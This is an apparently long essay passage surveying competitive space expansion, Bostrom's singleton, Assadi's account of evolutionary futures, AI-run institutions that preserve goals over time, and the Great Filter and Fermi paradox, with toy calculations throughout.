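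In a discussion thread, Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed about what this implies. Greenblatt suspected that a very small fraction of the available resources could send an enormous number of probes at nearly maximum speed, so using more wouldn't help. He said he hadn't looked into it seriously and might be completely wrong. Wei Dai replied with a language model's argument that the rising energy requirement would force competitors to turn almost all their matter into propulsion. A third participant objected that this argument needed numbers, because at some point getting still closer to light speed gains nothing useful. The participant added that most of the matter lies between home and the farthest galaxies, so the frontier would be far away before settlers could harvest that matter. Wei Dai agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive.

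A rough calculation favours Greenblatt on speed. Extra nines stay valuable for a long time, since a lag of 100,000 years is far too much if the rival started 10 light years away. At nine nines, or 99.9999999% of the speed of light, each kilogram delivered would require the mass-energy of about a million tonnes. Sending 500 tonnes at that speed to every one of the reachable universe's roughly $10^{22}$ stars would consume the mass-energy of 2.5 million Suns, a tiny fraction of the stars in a single large galaxy.

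Probes made of ordinary matter would probably fail well before nine nines. Gas between the stars hits a fast probe like a beam of high-energy protons. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would heat up to the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of the speed of light. A rod of the same length, with a cross-section of one square centimetre, could reach about 99.995%. A single heavy grain of dust could also destroy a small probe. Once both sides have reached the highest speed their materials can survive, more fuel gives neither an advantage.

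Below that limit, the richer side wins the race. If each side can see the other's plans, the richer one can send the same probes to the same destinations and use its remaining resources to make them faster. A Eudaimonian that held back some of its resources would then lose to an equally rich Locust that spent everything.

The poorer side can sometimes still win. In one of Sandberg's examples, two groups race to a destination 200 light years away. The first uses 80% of the resources of a solar system and arrives after 240 years. The second can reach only 55% of the speed of light and would need 361 years, but if it harvests nearby stars before dashing to the destination, it arrives after 214 years. To win, it must harvest for between seven and forty years. The first group could have done the same, so the strategy doesn't favor any particular set of values.

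Waiting can also be worthwhile if it leads to better engines. Over a billion light years, a speed gain of one part in a billion makes up for a delay of about a year. A civilisation that improves its probes while it thinks about what to do with the universe might therefore lose nothing by thinking. But once its technology stops improving, each further year of thought delays its expansion by a year.

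Sandberg concludes that settlers would use very little of the reachable universe to power their expansion, except when competitors are travelling at the speed limit. Those competitors might launch more and more probes as "lottery tickets", hoping that one arrives first or that a rival's breaks down. This race could consume any amount of resources.

Wei Dai makes much the same point with a toy model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each decides how much of its half to burn, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. If A burns $c_A$ and B burns $c_B$, then A ends up with

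$$U_A = 0.5 - c_A + \frac{c_A}{c_A + c_B}.$$

Each player does best to burn 0.25 of a galaxy when the other does the same. Each then finishes with 0.75 of a galaxy, but would have had a whole one if they had burned nothing and agreed to share the prize.

Now suppose B is a Locust and burns its entire half of the first galaxy. A's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which wins it 29% of the second galaxy and leaves it with 0.29 of the first, for a total of 0.59. If A copied the Locust exactly, it would win half of the second galaxy but have nothing left of the first. Strategy-stealing fails here because A does better by its own standards when it accepts a smaller share of the second galaxy than B gets.

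But it works again when the second galaxy is worth at least twice as much as the first, because A's best reply is then to burn everything, and the two sides tie. Early in the expansion, most of the reachable universe is still unclaimed, so Eudaimonians should match the Locusts. They should stop when little remains to be won, as Shulman expected, and let the Locusts have a larger share of the last few galaxies.

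Waste would be harder to avoid if probes gathered matter and copied themselves without stopping. A fleet of such probes would arrive at a whole galaxy at once, whereas an ordinary probe that reaches one star of a galaxy like the Milky Way still has 100,000 light years to cross. The fleet could therefore leave 10,000 years later than an ordinary probe of the same speed and still take most of the galaxy first. To use matter on the way, however, the fleet has to bring it up to its own speed, which requires pushing other matter backwards. This might leave the region behind the fleet nearly useless to anyone else.

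Critics answer that collecting fuel in flight would take a great deal of energy and pull the probes off course. The detours alone could matter, because a path 0.9% longer than a straight line cancels the gain from speeding up from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light. A probe that zigzagged at 8 degrees to either side of its course would lose more than it gained from the extra speed.

### Races that somebody wants

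Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. The first is a *negative-sum* race, in which every participant would prefer a different outcome. For example, two countries may both build huge arsenals when each would rather have a small one and spend the rest of the money on something else. A utilitarian and a paperclip-maker who burn galaxies to outrun each other are in the same position, since both wanted those galaxies. They have strong reason to make an agreement if they can enforce it.

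A Locust has no such reason, because it gets what it wants if burning a galaxy makes its next trip 1% faster. Carlsmith compares cooperating with a Locust to cooperating with a program that always defects. Restraint can't persuade the Locust to stop, and it will use whatever the other side leaves. If Locusts also need weapons to take territory, they may enjoy the arms race too.

He lists several other ways agents with good values might fall behind. They may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, which they count as a loss even if it helps them win. They may have frail biological humans to protect. Other values may be easier to spread by persuasion. Rivals may save resources by not minding what their successors come to value, or by acting without reflecting, even if this leads them into mistakes by their own standards.

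Most of these handicaps apply during the race, so Shulman's solution doesn't help with them. An agent can put off writing music for ten billion years, but it can't put off keeping its promises or protecting people who would die in the meantime. His Eudaimonians do well partly because they care only about how resources are finally used, not what happens on the way. Even that assumption fails if the probes can suffer. A commenter on his argument worried that every probe that ran out of energy might feel as though it were starving. Shulman replied that engines, fuel and shielding leave little room for computation, so happy lives at the destination should greatly outweigh any misery on the journey.

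One response to Carlsmith's talk distinguishes between values as the habits by which a culture or an animal survives and values as goals that have nothing to do with survival. Strategy-stealing looks plausible for an agent with values of the second kind, because the agent can adopt any habits that help it compete. But a people whose values are their way of life would have to give them up to compete.

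Carlsmith concedes that his list is slightly unfair to good values, since he can choose whichever rival would beat them. Agents with bad values may also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Pure Locusts may never exist, especially if they could arise only from a design that nobody wants. But he sees gradual pressure on agents to become more like them. An agent that starts to enjoy power for its own sake, as some ambitious people do, might gain a slight advantage over agents that see power only as a means.

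Estimates of the loss are little more than guesses. One commenter gives an 80% chance that space war mostly favours defenders, and so expects unrestrained Locusts to destroy about 20% of the future's value. This estimate treats the loss as nearly total if attackers have the advantage and close to zero otherwise. But even perfect defences would protect only what the Eudaimonians had already reached. If Locusts began with half the frontier and travelled equally fast, they would still get half the universe. The commenter adds that the most efficient large structures in space might be too cumbersome to dodge attacks, and so would take a lot of resources to defend.

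The same commenter gives about a 40% chance that advanced agents could cause *vacuum decay*, a change in the lowest-energy state of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. An agent wouldn't need to expand faster than others or own much to do this, so keeping up with it wouldn't protect them.

How bad it would be for Locusts to take territory depends on what they are like. Carlsmith points out that they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be very intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, their worlds would be full of consciousness. Competition might also keep their societies varied. He is less hopeful that they would be kind to the weak, since kindness doesn't obviously help anyone expand. He compares such a future to nature today, which people already judge differently.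 He still thinks the chance of a very bad outcome is too high to let the competition run without limits.

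## Whether selection can be stopped

If Carlsmith is right that the competition needs limits, someone must be able to impose them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, the researcher Assadi asks what could do so. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future needn't be bad, and not all competition leads to one, since people sometimes set up markets and elections on purpose. The test is whether anyone could choose beforehand. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he explains that approval afterwards is a poor test because agents tend to function better when they like the way they live, so whoever inhabits the future will probably think it reasonable.

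His main historical example is farming. An area of land yields more food to farmers than to hunter-gatherers, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Even a small advantage would have been enough. If farmers multiplied just 0.1% faster per year, they would have gone from 1% to 99% of the population in about 9,200 years. Early farmers had worse diets and more disease than foragers, and the writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity. (He treats this account as plausible rather than certain, and there are no memoirs by reluctant farmers to confirm it.)

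People today do many things that don't help them compete. They have few children, and many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspects this freedom is temporary. New technology now arrives so quickly that selection has little time to spread the practices best suited to the old technology. If the laws of physics allow only one best way to do most tasks, technological change must eventually slow down, and selection will have time to act again. A late attempt to stop selection might not help much, since the agents making it would already have the values competition had given them.

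Assadi sees three ways to avoid this selection pressure. A world government could ban practices that help people compete but that almost nobody wants. Several independent powers could agree to give up these practices. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals.

### The case for a singleton

Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution. For example, suppose fitness-maximisers and eudaemonic agents each own half of a country's wealth. The fitness-maximisers' wealth grows by 3% a year and the eudaemonic agents' by 1%. If the government takes 1% of the fitness-maximisers' wealth each year and gives it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 2% a year, and each group keeps its half indefinitely.

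If a neighbouring country contains only fitness-maximisers and has no such tax, it grows by 3% a year. If the two countries start equally rich, the neighbour is 2.7 times as rich as the first after a century and about 17,000 times as rich after a millennium. The tax stops selection between agents inside the first country, but there is still selection between countries. A singleton avoids this problem because it has no neighbours.

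A singleton could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but Bostrom considers this crude because outsourcing would be the most efficient way to do many jobs. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds. Agents would then outsource only the tasks where the gain was larger than the tax. He wouldn't have the singleton remove every fitness-maximiser, since many would be harmless or useful, as other species are to humans, but it might ban creating the most dangerous types.

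Bostrom argues that a eudaemonic way of life may need a subsidy even if people value it enough to pay for it themselves, because the long-term survival of eudaemonic agents is a public good. Suppose a million people would each gain 100 from that survival, and a fund could guarantee it if everyone paid 1. They would all be better off if they all paid. But one missing payment makes almost no difference to the fund, so each person does better by keeping the money.

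A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictator, a superintelligent machine or a stable alliance of great powers. Bostrom also includes a shared moral code, if it provides for its own enforcement. He expects a singleton eventually if the historical trend towards larger political units continues. Assadi sees the same trend, from bands of foragers to superpowers, but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world.

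A world government might form voluntarily. International bodies already have some influence. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from countries it believes are trying to build weapons, but it can't use force against a country that defies it. A new religion or ideology might achieve more. Assadi notes that someone in 600 AD who wondered whether one state would ever control the Middle East and North Africa would probably have thought of the Persians and the Byzantines, and not foreseen the rise of Islam.

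The other route is conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%, which looks too high. If the country's output grew relative to the rest of the world's by the same factor as Britain's did, its share would reach about 76%. Reaching 95% would require a factor about six times as large. Wealth also may not determine whether a country can conquer the others. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. If only one nuclear power learned to block missiles, it might conquer the world without first becoming richer.

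### Institutions run by AI

To stop selection, a singleton would have to last. If its chance of collapse were one in a million per year, it would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years, but only about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten million. Life on Earth could continue for much longer than that.

Some writers think advanced AI could make institutions far more durable. Holden Karnofsky calls his own discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy" in *Weak point in "most important century"*. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the case in detail in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AIs and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue almost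 any set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes how an institution could use AI to preserve its constitution. The founders would write the constitution and train an AI to understand and enforce it. They would make sure that every military and police AI obeys the constitution, and they would store copies of the original AI in many places. The AIs in daily use would keep learning, which might change how they interpret their instructions, so the institution would occasionally restart an original copy to check them. Forethought compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution.

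An AI has to learn in order to handle new situations, and learning may alter its goals. Preventing this is harder than copying the goals without error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, for an important decision, the institution could restart several fresh copies, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But a vote doesn't help if the same bad argument persuades all the copies.

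An institution could protect itself from such arguments by keeping its AIs away from them. At the extreme, this would mean ending progress in philosophy, and perhaps in technology. That would make its goals more secure but could leave it unable to escape a dying Earth or resist a more advanced rival.

These claims are about what is feasible, and they depend on engineers learning to give AIs the intended goals reliably, which they can't do yet. But Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilize by default if AIs could gather resources equally well whatever their final goals were, which is Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. They think this is especially likely if people no longer died of old age and technology had stopped changing.

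### Oppression, decay and distance

Bostrom admits that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide oppressive regime. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes on this danger, thinks such a regime could be more stable than past dictatorships. Its leaders would have no outside world in which to see a better way of life, and they could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could then avoid all change, which would be easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

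Advanced technology would remove some of the usual ways dictatorships end. Forethought imagines a Stalin who uploads himself and fills the Politburo, the army and the police with his own copies. Most new citizens would probably be AIs, and a ruler could design them to approve of the regime. If they were certain never to rebel, the ruler would not need to watch them. The methods that could protect eudaemonic lives for a million years would work equally well for protecting a tyranny.

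Even a well-meaning singleton would have to restrict some freedoms. Finnveden and colleagues expect it to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding rival powers or settling space outside its control. (Governments that forbid expansion are also one proposed explanation for why nobody has seen signs of aliens.)

Stopping selection early may also prevent some good changes. People who care about the distant future tend to save more than those who care mostly about the present, so their share of the world's wealth should grow. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether this could favour altruists, who have a reason to save for people not yet born. It treats the idea cautiously, because patient egoists and fanatics would gain too. Still, a singleton that fixed everyone's share of wealth at the start would prevent all of these groups from increasing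 their shares, including any with good values.

Assadi reports that Hanson worries a world government would "rot". Organisms, firms, legal systems and software all seem to decay with age, and a government without competitors might get steadily worse at its job. This is in tension with Caplan's fear, since a rotting regime might collapse and free its subjects. But it might also govern badly for a very long time, because nobody could replace it. Restarting an original AI could preserve the regime's goals, but it wouldn't stop the regime's laws from becoming more tangled with each amendment.

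Space settlement would make any government harder to maintain. Suppose a colony 100 light years away rebels. The news takes a century to reach the capital, and the first ships take at least another century to arrive. If the colony doubles its resources every 20 years, by then it will have about a thousand times the resources it had when it rebelled.

Bostrom proposes building loyalty into space colonists before they leave. Each colonist would have a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. These laws would require it to give its descendants the same desire, and would require stricter checks as technology improved. The chance that a new generation defects would then approach zero. A singleton could also delay settling distant stars until it had the technology to do this.

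The risk of defection would have to fall quickly. If it stayed at one in a million per generation, a line of descent would have about a 37% chance of remaining loyal for a million generations. If it started at 1% and halved with each generation, the chance that the line ever defected would be less than 2%. A singleton with many colonies needs an even lower risk for each of them. If each of a million colonies has one chance in a million of defecting, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A single defection could restart the race if the rebels can expand faster than everyone else, since Hanson's argument about sooners suggests police ships would struggle to catch them.

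### Agreements without a ruler

People sometimes manage shared resources without a government forcing them to. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, then each moved to the next spot every day. They watched for cheats and settled disputes themselves. Assadi takes this case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, and adds that countries cooperated to limit the gases that damage the ozone layer.

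Great powers face harder problems than fishers who can see each other's boats. War destroys things that both sides want, so they should prefer a settlement that reflects their chances of winning. Assadi, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, gives two reasons why even rational powers may fail to reach one. Each may know things about its own strength that it can't reveal without giving away an advantage. They may also be unable to bind themselves to a deal. Suppose both sides agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning, so it gets 60% of the disputed land. The land makes it stronger, and nothing prevents it from demanding more later.

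Technology might help with both problems. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. It might let a country prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without disclosing where its weapons are. Countries could also deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it. Forethought suggests that two countries could train all their military and police AIs to uphold the same treaty.

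Each side would then need to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the machines. A programming contest in 2015 asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked sound but could be used to cheat. The winning program could be made to accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have got credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping its real ones. Neural networks may be even harder to check. Assadi doubts that future AIs will find their own networks much easier to read or alter than people find their brains.

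Greater wealth might also make agreement easier, because rich people value extra wealth less. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of his wealth, and a war gives him a 60% chance of doubling his wealth and a 40% chance of being left with 1. If he starts with 2, his average satisfaction is 0.83 from war and 0.69 from peace, so he fights. If he starts with 1,000, it is 4.6 from war and 6.9 from peace, so he doesn't. But this restraint depends on human psychology, as Assadi recognises. An agent that valued every unit of wealth equally would fight in both cases, and fitness-maximisers might well value wealth that way.

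Bostrom describes how eudaemonic agents could survive even if war did break out. Eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximisers would probably form mixed alliances, each trying to recruit agents that hadn't yet joined one. If advanced agents could prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate good terms with the eventual winners, who couldn't betray them afterwards.

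The eudaemonic agents' terms would depend on how badly the others needed them. If two alliances each had 45% of the military strength and the eudaemonic agents had the remaining 10%, each alliance would need them to gain a majority, unless it joined with its enemy. If one alliance already had 60%, they would have little to offer it. Bostrom regards a war between alliances as a wasteful and risky detour in any case. The winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, which the parties could have created without fighting, and it would still have to control selection among its own members.

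### Bargaining between value systems

Agents with different values might also want different parts of the universe. Forethought imagines a case in which most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the minority. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. Advanced AIs could find many such trades and write contracts that nobody could break.

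Two groups that want the same galaxies can both do better by sharing them than by dividing them. Suppose one group values only bliss and the other only wisdom. If they divide the galaxies equally, each gets half of what it could have achieved with all of them. If they instead fill every galaxy with people who are both blissful and wise, each might get 90%. Sharing offers no gain if it can't achieve more than 50% for each group. Forethought expects this to be common among groups that value every extra galaxy equally and have very specific ideas about how to use it. Two religions that each want the universe to worship a different god are an example.

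Bargaining also creates opportunities for threats. An agent that doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture vast numbers of them unless an agent that does care gives up its resources. Forethought considers this a serious problem because carrying out a small number of threats could cancel a great deal of good. For example, if resources can do a hundred times as much harm as good, the harm from using 1% of them to carry out threats would outweigh all the good the other 99% could do.

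Not every competitor will want a bargain, because a Locust that enjoys the race has little reason to end it. Even agents that share the same moral view may fail to act on it if each fears falling behind. Forethought lists this as one way humanity might never choose its future.

### Security through defence

The native people of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because for a long time farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi uses them to illustrate how a strong enough defence makes both governments and treaties unnecessary, because a group that nobody can conquer doesn't need to match its rivals' growth.

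This challenges Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can control evolution. In the earlier example, the country that taxes its fitness-maximisers falls steadily behind its neighbour, but that need not matter to its people if the neighbour can't take what they have. However, as long as the neighbour keeps growing faster, the defence advantage would have to be enormous. If conquest required a thousand times the defender's wealth, the neighbour would be rich enough after about 700 years. A country would be much safer if both sides had already run out of new resources and stopped growing.

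Distance might eventually protect agents completely from outside competitors. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. If eudaemonic agents put off their pleasures until then, as Shulman proposes, they could enjoy them safely.

### The chance that nothing stops it

Assadi combines the three ways out into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. Let $W$ be a world government, $M$ strong multilateral coordination and $D$ a strong defence advantage. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are absent, then

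$$P(\text{evolutionary}) \ge P(\text{no } W)\cdot P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W)\cdot P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W,\ \text{no } M).$$

He doesn't put numbers into the formula, so these figures are only illustrations. If each of the three has an even chance, the bound is $0.5^3$, or 12.5%. Getting it below 1% with equal confidence in each requires being about 80% sure of each, since $0.2^3$ is 0.8%. Someone more than 99% sure of a world government would get below 1% with no confidence in the other two.

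The second and third probabilities are conditional, which can make a large difference. A world that never forms a government may be one whose powers don't trust each other, which would also make treaties difficult. If the chance of no government is 50%, the chance of no strong coordination given that is 70%, and the chance of no strong defence given both is 60%, the bound rises to 21%. Assadi would also reduce the bound to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. A 20% chance of that would reduce a bound of 12.5% to 10%.

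The true chance that selection continues could be much higher than the bound, because a world government might exist but fail to control selection, or it might collapse after a few centuries. But the bound is too high if something other than a world government, such as strategy-stealing, could stop selection.

Even if competition is likely to decide the future, people may not be able to do much about it. Assadi points out that if this outcome is likely because deliberate decisions have little effect on history, then a deliberate attempt to stop it will probably have little effect too.

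His formula also leaves out a difficulty that he credits to Finnveden. A civilisation that stops competition at home will face it again when it meets a civilisation from another planet. *AGI and Lock-in* likewise lists aliens among the few things that could end a dominant institution. A singleton that had taxed growth for a million years would be in the position of the taxed country in the earlier example, and its new neighbour might have spent that time growing as fast as it could.

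## What the Great Filter implies about surviving civilisations

No alien civilisation has reached Earth so far, and astronomers can explain what they see in the sky very well without one. *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) treats this absence as evidence about humanity's future. Life on Earth has spread into nearly every place where it can survive, and a few individuals are enough to start an expansion. When imperial China closed itself to exploration for a time, Europeans explored instead. Hanson therefore gives our descendants a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of starting to spread through the universe, at nearly the speed of light, within the next million years. If millions of earlier civilisations had the same chance, some of them should have reached Earth by now.

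Hanson lists nine steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads through space: a suitable star system, a molecule that can reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, a civilisation like today's, and the settlement of the universe. About a billion trillion stars are close enough for settlers to have reached us, and apparently none of them has produced any. At least one step must therefore be very unlikely, or several must be unlikely together. Hanson calls whatever makes the whole sequence so improbable the Great Filter.

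If there are $N$ stars and each has a chance $p$ of completing all the steps, the chance that none does is about

$$P(\text{none}) \approx e^{-Np}.$$

With $N = 10^{21}$ and $p = 10^{-20}$, we would expect ten expanding civilisations, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 22,000. So $p$ is probably around $10^{-21}$ or lower. No single step has to be that unlikely. Hanson's more detailed count has eleven steps, and if each has a 1% chance of success, $p$ is $10^{-22}$. Even if life arose only once per galaxy, that wouldn't explain why nobody has arrived from another galaxy.

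### An early filter or a late one

If the unlikely steps are behind us, almost no planet produces a civilisation like ours, and humanity has already been lucky. If they are ahead of us, many civilisations reach our stage but almost none settle other stars. Bostrom's *Where Are They?* makes the same distinction.

Hanson concludes that signs of life elsewhere would probably be bad news. If Mars once had simple life that arose independently, the first steps must be fairly easy, so more of the filter must lie in the later ones. If one star in a billion has produced a civilisation like ours, there would have been a trillion of them. None has spread this far, so the chance of going from this stage to a lasting expansion would be about one in a trillion at best.

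A late filter would have to stop almost every civilisation that reached our stage. If a million reached it and 99% destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. Destruction would also have to come early, because once people lived throughout the solar system, a war could hardly kill them all unless it destroyed the Sun. Hanson thinks that most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence. He would still take extra care, for example by building sealed habitats where some people could survive a disaster. That might not help much against a late filter, since nearly every civilisation at this stage would have failed, presumably including many that had the same idea.

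### Why an empty galaxy may be unsurprising

The *Fermi paradox* is the conflict between the lack of any sign of other civilisations and the belief that the galaxy should contain many. That belief often comes from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets with life, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue that the paradox arises because people enter a single best guess for each factor, as if they knew its value.

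"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the chance is one in a billion per star. We would then expect 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy would be about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. But if we draw each factor uniformly at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but it depends heavily on a few draws that produce very crowded galaxies. In half of the draws, the expected number is below nine.

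The most uncertain term in the Drake equation is how often life begins. Sandberg and colleagues model that rate as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. Accounting for the lack of evidence of other civilisations raises that chance to between 53% and 99.6%. The lowest figure assumes only that a search of 1,000 stars has found nothing, while the highest is based on nobody having settled our part of the galaxy. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe rises from 38% to between 39% and 85%.

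They also conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will survive. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are a billion suitable planets, and that life and then civilisation are equally likely to arise on all of them or on practically none. Suppose also that a civilisation's chance of spreading visibly is equally likely to be 1% or one in 10,000. If life is common, there should be 10 million or 100,000 visible civilisations. Silence rules out both, so life must be rare, but we have learned nothing about which chance of spreading is right.

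This result depends on which possibilities we allow at the start. If we add a third, equally likely possibility, that a civilisation's chance of spreading is one in a trillion, silence no longer rules out common life. The silence also raises the probability of this very strong late filter from a third to a half. Sandberg and colleagues assume that at least 1% of civilisations become detectable, though some may last only a century. They accept that their conclusion could change if that fraction were radically uncertain, or if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the past steps to less than about seven powers of ten.

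### Did evolution on Earth depend on luck?

One argument for an early filter comes from the timing of human evolution. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans took about half the Sun's lifetime to appear. Nothing obvious connects the speed of evolution with the lifetime of a star, so this would be a strange coincidence if evolution normally took a few million years or a few billion. But if it normally takes far longer than any star lasts, the few planets that produce observers will mostly do so late. Carter concluded that our existence depended on one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. Later writers proposed more hard steps.

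Hanson gives the example of having an hour to pick five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where you open all five in time, the last two take about a quarter of an hour each on average, though one is ten times as hard as the other. Hard steps in the history of life should therefore be roughly evenly spaced, and their timing doesn't reveal how hard they were.

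The usual candidates (the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans) do look evenly spaced, with an average gap of 840 million years. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) nevertheless doubt that any of them was improbable. The main reason to think they were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. But the first success may have prevented later ones. For instance, the first photosynthetic bacteria to produce oxygen may have outcompeted any newcomers. Other successes may also have died out without leaving a trace. Plants and algae can photosynthesise because an ancestor absorbed bacteria more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found a group of amoebae whose ancestors had done the same thing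 about 100 million years ago. Only three species of these amoebae are known, and if they had died out long ago, nobody would know about them.

Mills and colleagues also have a different explanation for our late arrival, which is that humans may have evolved about as soon as Earth could support them. People need at least half of today's level of oxygen in the air, and Earth has reliably had that much for only the last 9% of its history.

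Mills and colleagues say that they haven't disproved the hard-steps model, but they claim that the Great Filter depends on it, which is only partly true. Hanson's argument requires an unlikely step somewhere, but that step could be the formation of a planet with the right mass and chemistry. If such planets are common and evolution on them usually leads to something like humans, the silence becomes harder to explain and a late filter more likely. Mills and colleagues note that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by their failure, because they have searched so little of the sky. This is a good explanation for the lack of signals, but it is less convincing for the lack of settlers, who could have crossed the galaxy in about 100 million years even in slow ships.

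By measuring the gases around distant planets, future telescopes may help to show whether the origin of life is a hard step. If it is, gases produced by living things should be rare even on planets like Earth.

### Are the survivors peaceful?

Some astronomers who thought intelligent life was common explained the silence by the character of the civilisations that last. In 1983, Carl Sagan and William Newman argued, in a passage that Hanson quotes, that violent civilisations don't survive for long after they invent weapons that could destroy them. They thought the others had learned to live with their neighbours in mutual respect, so the only societies that last long enough to settle much of the galaxy are those "least likely to engage in aggressive galactic imperialism". In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), the writer David Brin says that Sagan had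 clear political and moral motives for this view. The view also let people keep their high estimates for the number of planets with intelligent life.

Michael Papagiannis reached a similar conclusion in 1984 from the limits to growth. He argued that because stars are so far apart, every civilisation must eventually use up the resources it can reach. He expected that only civilisations that replaced material growth with other goals would survive, which would leave a galaxy full of stable and "highly ethical and spiritual" societies. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) makes the more modest claim that we may see no other civilisations because exponential growth can't last.

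A civilisation can fill the galaxy without exponential growth, which can't last because even territory in space grows too slowly to support it. If settlers move 10 light years further every 10,000 years, they cross the galaxy in 100 million years, a small fraction of its age, even though their territory grows by no more than about 0.0003% a year after the first million years. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) finds that settling the whole galaxy should take less than a billion years. It describes many arguments from sustainability as committing a "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that every group behaves in the same way.

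Sagan and Newman recognised that restraint would have to be nearly universal, and thought it would apply to "every individual" with very high precision. If 10,000 restrained civilisations each had a 99.9% chance of never producing a group that leaves to settle other stars, we would still expect ten expansions. Hanson objects that nobody has given a reason to expect such reliability. He adds that even if a crisis once removed the urge to expand, selection would bring it back as long as people could still differ.

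Sagan and Newman also argued, in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017), that if people stopped dying of old age, they would need strict limits on population, and space travel would be more dangerous than staying at home. Selection would then remove those who cared less about a long life, and leave a society committed to staying as it was. However, Sagan and Newman assume that everyone reproduces at the same rate to begin with. If some travellers have more descendants than those who stay, selection could favour travel despite the danger. An upload could also leave a copy at home and risk very little.

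### How most survivors and most expanders can differ

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations develop weapons that could destroy them, and that half are restrained and half aggressive. Suppose also that 10% of the restrained civilisations survive, compared with 1% of the aggressive ones.

| | Restrained | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 500 |
| Survive | 50 | 5 |
| Expand into space | 1 | 5 |

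Sagan and Newman are right about the survivors in this example, since 50 of the 55 are restrained. But if all five aggressive survivors expand and only one of the 50 restrained ones does, five of the six expanding civilisations are aggressive. If all six expand equally fast and start at about the same time, the aggressive ones end up with roughly five sixths of the territory.

In general, the ratio of aggressive to restrained expanders is

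$$\frac{n_A}{n_R}\times\frac{s_A}{s_R}\times\frac{e_A}{e_R},$$

where $n$ is the number of civilisations of each type at the start, $s$ is the fraction that survive and $e$ is the fraction of survivors that expand. Here it is $1 \times 0.1 \times 50 = 5$. Aggressive civilisations are ten times less likely to survive, but the survivors are 50 times more likely to expand. If only one aggressive civilisation in 10,000 survived, the ratio would be 0.05, and about 95% of expanders would be restrained.

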